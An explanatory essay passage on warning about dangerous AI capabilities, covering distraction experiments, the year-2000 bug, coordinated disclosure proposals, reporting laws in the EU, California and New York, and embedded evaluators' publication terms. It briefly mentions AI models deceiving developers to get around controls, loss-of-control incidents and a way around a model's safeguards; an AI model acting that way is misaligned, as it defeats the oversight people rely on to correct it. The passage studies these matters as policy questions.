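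A warning might also distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI wiping out humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

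The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe. The headlines may have distracted people from present harms in the second experiment, where those who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

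This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But people can rate every danger highly, while a regulator with 20 inspectors has to choose which ones to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

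A September 2026 Washington Post editorial, summarised in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argued that people who build AI have no special knowledge of machines that don't yet exist, or of how society will adapt to them. It said their warnings could still push Congress to overregulate and so hold back a promising technology, and it called for "humility and patience". Critics of the warnings can have motives too, as the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, had co-founded an AI company the year before.

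Not knowing what future machines will do doesn't show that they will be safe, so humility alone can't settle how much to regulate. Some rules don't depend on the warnings being right. Thomas Claburn of The Register was unpersuaded by the talk of extinction but still wanted laws that would send executives to prison when their models do harm. Overregulation was not imminent at the time either. Axios expected Congress to hold back, and President Trump said AI would do more good than bad. The Post's concern is more serious for a rule that is costly, rests on one uncertain forecast and has no review date, because such a rule could outlast the evidence for it.

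### Telling overreaction from a proportionate response

When a danger doesn't appear, people who took precautions say the precautions worked, while those who took none say they were needless. The outcome alone doesn't show who is right. A fairer way to judge the precautions is to apply the cost-loss rule to what people could have known when they acted, then check whether they cut back as better evidence came in. The faults they found, and what happened to others who did less, show how good their original estimate of the danger was.

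The year-2000 bug is a useful case here because Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, put his estimates on record. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Anderson recalls telling a university seminar in July 1998 that there was perhaps a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than two days. He gave 15 per cent to lesser disruption, 60 per cent to indirect damage from business failures abroad and 20 per cent to no measurable damage. He thought these estimates were fairly typical of engineers working on the problem.

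A very large effort was defensible in mid-1998. At a 5 per cent probability, spending $100 billion makes sense if it averts a loss of more than $2 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the United States then produced in a year. A long failure of power and banking might have cost that much. Anderson's 5 per cent was a rough estimate for Britain, and it presumably allowed for repairs already under way, so the risk without any repairs would have been higher.

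The work done in 1999 is harder to defend. Early that year, Cambridge's departments and colleges, which treated patients, flew aircraft and ran particle accelerators, reported that most of their faulty systems needed only a date reset in January 2000. A few had to be discarded, including three intruder alarms and some laboratory counters. None of the faults would have seriously disrupted the university even if everyone had ignored them until 2000. The Senate committee reports that tests late in 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent for chips built into equipment, compared with earlier projections of 2 to 3 per cent.

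By then it made sense to finish work on the systems whose failure could kill people or stop a bank, and to leave the rest until they broke. If a computer will take ten minutes to fix in January, replacing it in advance is a waste even when the fault is certain. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that had no critical systems but was still advised to check its microwave ovens, and one Cambridge department asked for a new microwave.

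The response was therefore proportionate for critical systems but excessive for many others, and it became more excessive as 1999 went on. Quiggin blames lopsided incentives. A manager who paid for needless repairs could later say they had worked, while one who waited risked blame and a lawsuit if anything failed. Secrecy made the overreaction worse. Anderson complained that many organisations had spent a fortune on the bug and refused to share what they had found. His account of Cambridge's reassuring results is itself dated 11 December 1999, three weeks before the deadline.

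## Who should be told first, and what does the law require?

Secrecy made the overreaction to the year-2000 bug worse, but nobody was waiting to exploit that bug. If a developer announces that an AI system can break into a common router, criminals find out on the same day as the manufacturer. Under most proposals, whoever has an early result therefore first tells the few people who can reduce the danger, then the government, and finally the public.

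The cost-loss rule supports that order. In the earlier router example, a 5 per cent risk would justify precautions by the manufacturer but not by the hospital or the shop, so telling the manufacturer privately does as much good as a public warning, without alerting criminals. At 15 per cent, the hospital needs to know too.

A secret also becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person told has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200.

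### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In cybersecurity, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapt this custom to AI abilities that seriously threaten security or public safety, some of which can also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts and arrived at this sequence:

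1. A finder discovers the ability. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator under contract, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. Outside finders also tell the developer.
3. The coordinator sorts reports by subject and urgency and sends them to a working group led by a suitable agency. The Department of Energy, for example, might lead on nuclear weapons. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the case goes to the president and the National Security Council.
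4. The defenders check the finding and respond. They include government agencies, AI companies and firms such as makers of synthetic DNA.
5. The public learns of the ability after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

In the paper's main example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking vital infrastructure. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms it. The developer tightens security, and government agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve little. This outcome depends on the defenders finishing most of the repairs within that year.

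O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines for reporting, and they cite cybersecurity rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident and federal agencies one hour. Their proposal covers uncertain results as well as finished ones, and they suggest that the system should also cover what developers expect of models they have not yet trained.

They estimate that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. Most reports would come from five to ten companies. If definitions were vague, companies afraid of liability would report everything and could swamp the coordinator. Officials might also disagree about urgency if one took "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

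People who discover dangerous AI capabilities currently have good reasons to say nothing. Companies fear that trade secrets will leak, and a researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may be breaking the law. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) expect such obstacles to lead people either to disclose nothing or to disclose too early, as when a researcher with nobody to tell posts the details online.

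A private warning also needs a deadline for publication. CERT/CC, a long-established coordinator for software flaws, normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the maker, even if there is no fix, so the maker can't delay publication indefinitely. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a similar centre for flaws in AI systems, which would set the delay and decide on requests to extend it.

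A publication deadline is harder to set for an AI capability than for a security flaw, because defenders can fix a flaw in a router but can't remove models' ability to attack routers. One option is to publish shortly before other developers are likely to catch up. Even open-weight models are usually within a year of the leaders, so the delay would rarely be much longer than that.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* covers only US companies, law and government. The paper was meant to build on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report certain test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn those rules, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

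### Sharing before the threshold

A developer that waits to report until a model reaches a capability threshold may leave defenders too little time. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers also report the smaller skills that a dangerous ability requires. It groups these skills into zones, from basic skills to those just short of the "red line". Developers would report each skill as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model.

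The reports would go to government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, such as the EU's AI Office. The closer a skill was to the red line, the more strictly the institute would guard the information, if necessary by classifying it. Institutes would also alert each other when a model reached a listed skill, if the recipient could keep the information secure.

If a skill really is necessary for a dangerous ability, a model without it can't have that ability, but a model with it may never develop the ability, so alerts at early zones are often false. Suppose that out of 100 models, 5 will become dangerous, 40 have the first necessary skill and 10 have all but the last. An alert at the first zone gives more lead time than one at the last, but it is false 88 per cent of the time rather than 50 per cent. An institute can accept the higher figure if it responds only by running another test.

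The larger difficulty is knowing which skills a worrying ability requires, because most such abilities have no known precursor. A model might also gain the ability without the expected skill, and a regulator who relied on that skill's absence would be falsely reassured.

### A weekly council and a fusion centre

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a council that would look at weak signals together (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was.

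Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. It would go to one White House official, who could order more government tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law.

Like other routine reporting, a fixed weekly meeting should reduce the fear of blame. But a council that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will always find one. Unless it also states how probable each story is, the official will soon have trouble telling which ones are likely.

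*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI threat fusion centre through which companies and the government would exchange classified information. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and what their models could do, and the government would share intelligence about who was seeking weapons and how. The centre would also test models using classified knowledge. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, would start with biology, where no such channel exists.

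Her example of what happens without one is Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced the company to withdraw that model and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the reason, which it described as a narrow way around the safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. A company that has been through this may hesitate to tell officials about its next uncertain result.

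Hersman wants to encourage companies to share by barring the use of their reports to punish them and by protecting those that act in good faith from liability. The centre would not receive logs that identified users. She also lists legal obstacles. A company that passes on controlled weapons information may break export law, competitors that pool information may break antitrust law, and only a few US citizens would get security clearances.

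The rule against punishment may prevent regulators from using a company's report against it, even if the company tells the centre about a danger and then does nothing. The rule would work better if it covered the act of reporting but not what the company did afterwards.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws requires a developer to tell the public about an unconfirmed result from a model still in training, but some let uncertain evidence reach officials.

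| Rule | What triggers it | Who is told | Does it cover uncertain results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | An expert panel has reason to suspect a risk | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The developer writes or updates its safety framework | The AI Office, with a public summary if needed | Yes, including forecasts |
| California's SB 53, public report | The developer releases a new model | The public | Only if they are in the risk assessment |
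| SB 53, confidential summary | The developer has assessed risks from internal use | The state's emergency office, usually every three months | Only if they are in the risk assessment |
| SB 53, incident report | A critical safety incident | The emergency office, within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | A state office, within 72 hours | Only doubt about whether an incident has happened |

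#### The European Union

Article 90 of the EU AI Act allows a panel of independent scientists to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information it considers relevant. The panel doesn't need a completed test, a probability or proof of harm, but a general worry about AI isn't enough.

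After an alert, the European Commission can demand documents, test the model or ask the company to restrict it, but it isn't required to. The alert doesn't have to be made public.

The Act also contains a small forecasting duty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can usually predict the number of operations far more reliably than they can predict a model's abilities.

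Companies may sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers and forecast when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Readers could later score these forecasts for accuracy, but companies only have to publish a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has refused.

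#### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, so the public may get no warning before then.

The confidential summaries can arrive earlier because they cover models that a company uses internally. California exempts these summaries from its public records law. Each developer assesses the risks according to its own framework. A worrying result could be three months old before the state receives it.

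SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers both honest false alarms and honest reassurances that prove wrong. A company could break the law by exaggerating a danger to attract investors or by knowingly playing one down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper category.

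Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks have some protection if they report a danger before they are certain of it. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, though the protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

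SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it as a loss of control under SB 53. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

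#### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Under the bill the legislature first passed, the deadline ran from when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had happened, so a company couldn't wait for certainty. The deadline applies only to incidents that have already happened, not to signs of a coming ability. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

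### May the embedded evaluators publish?

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could notice an early result that no law requires the company to report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

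Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

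The terms now differ from one evaluator to another.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like that of the company's own risk staff | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biology and chemistry chapter of a risk report | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask for redactions |
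| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and safety tests for about six weeks | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. The outside evaluator METR doesn't get customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

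METR used these rights in November in its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Its access still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that outsiders could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that a speed-up above two was plausible, so the public received the central estimate without the uncertainty. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

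Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. Zvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They also let Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

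NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve a team's members and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

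The restriction on Transluce matters most for early warnings, because a new danger is likely to appear first in an unreleased model, and Transluce is not allowed to tell the public what it finds there. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a flaw in a safeguard, as long as the delay has an end date.

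Financial ties can also limit an evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory if they have other significant business with it.

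These arrangements are voluntary, and their terms vary. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without needing company approval, which it called a meaningful improvement on earlier deals. A few months later, it again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Confidential or public?

A confidential warning is most justified when a few people can remove the danger and publicity would help someone cause it. OpenAI's private reports to software maintainers about the flaws Astra had found are a good example. If such a finding proves wrong, a few engineers lose some days of work, but share prices don't fall and hospitals don't switch off equipment in response.

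But a confidential warning fails if anyone in the chain doesn't pass it on. If a company, a coordinator and a senior official each pass on 80 per cent of the true warnings they receive, only 51 per cent get past all three. Easterly's own examples show how warnings can fail. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a memo inside the US government flagged suspicious people at Arizona flight schools. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at a contractor warned that cold could damage its seals. Both warnings reached officials, but neither led to enough action. Public warnings might have failed too, but they would have let others press for a response.

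Officials can also come to share the interests of the companies they hear from. Most experts on a weekly council would work for the developers under discussion, and the officials' government may want its own companies to beat foreign rivals. Customers, foreign governments and smaller firms would have no seat on the council. Outsiders also couldn't correct mistakes in a classified assessment. Marcus could try to correct OpenAI's 2024 biology study only because OpenAI had published it.

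Confidential warnings are also hard to score, because a developer could later mention only the ones that came true. To prevent this, the developer could publish a numbered, dated digital fingerprint of each warning. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the warning's text that doesn't reveal the text. Once the warnings were made public, anyone could check that the text and its stated probability had not changed, and a gap in the numbers would show that a warning was missing.

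A developer can often publish part of a warning while keeping the rest confidential. It could announce that it has found signs of a cyber ability, how likely it thinks the danger is, which agency it has told and when it will say more, without naming the software at risk. Rivals and criminals would still learn that the ability may be possible, but this does little harm if the danger will stay secret for only a few weeks anyway. The developer has a better reason to wait if nobody else is likely to develop the ability for a year and the defenders are already at work.
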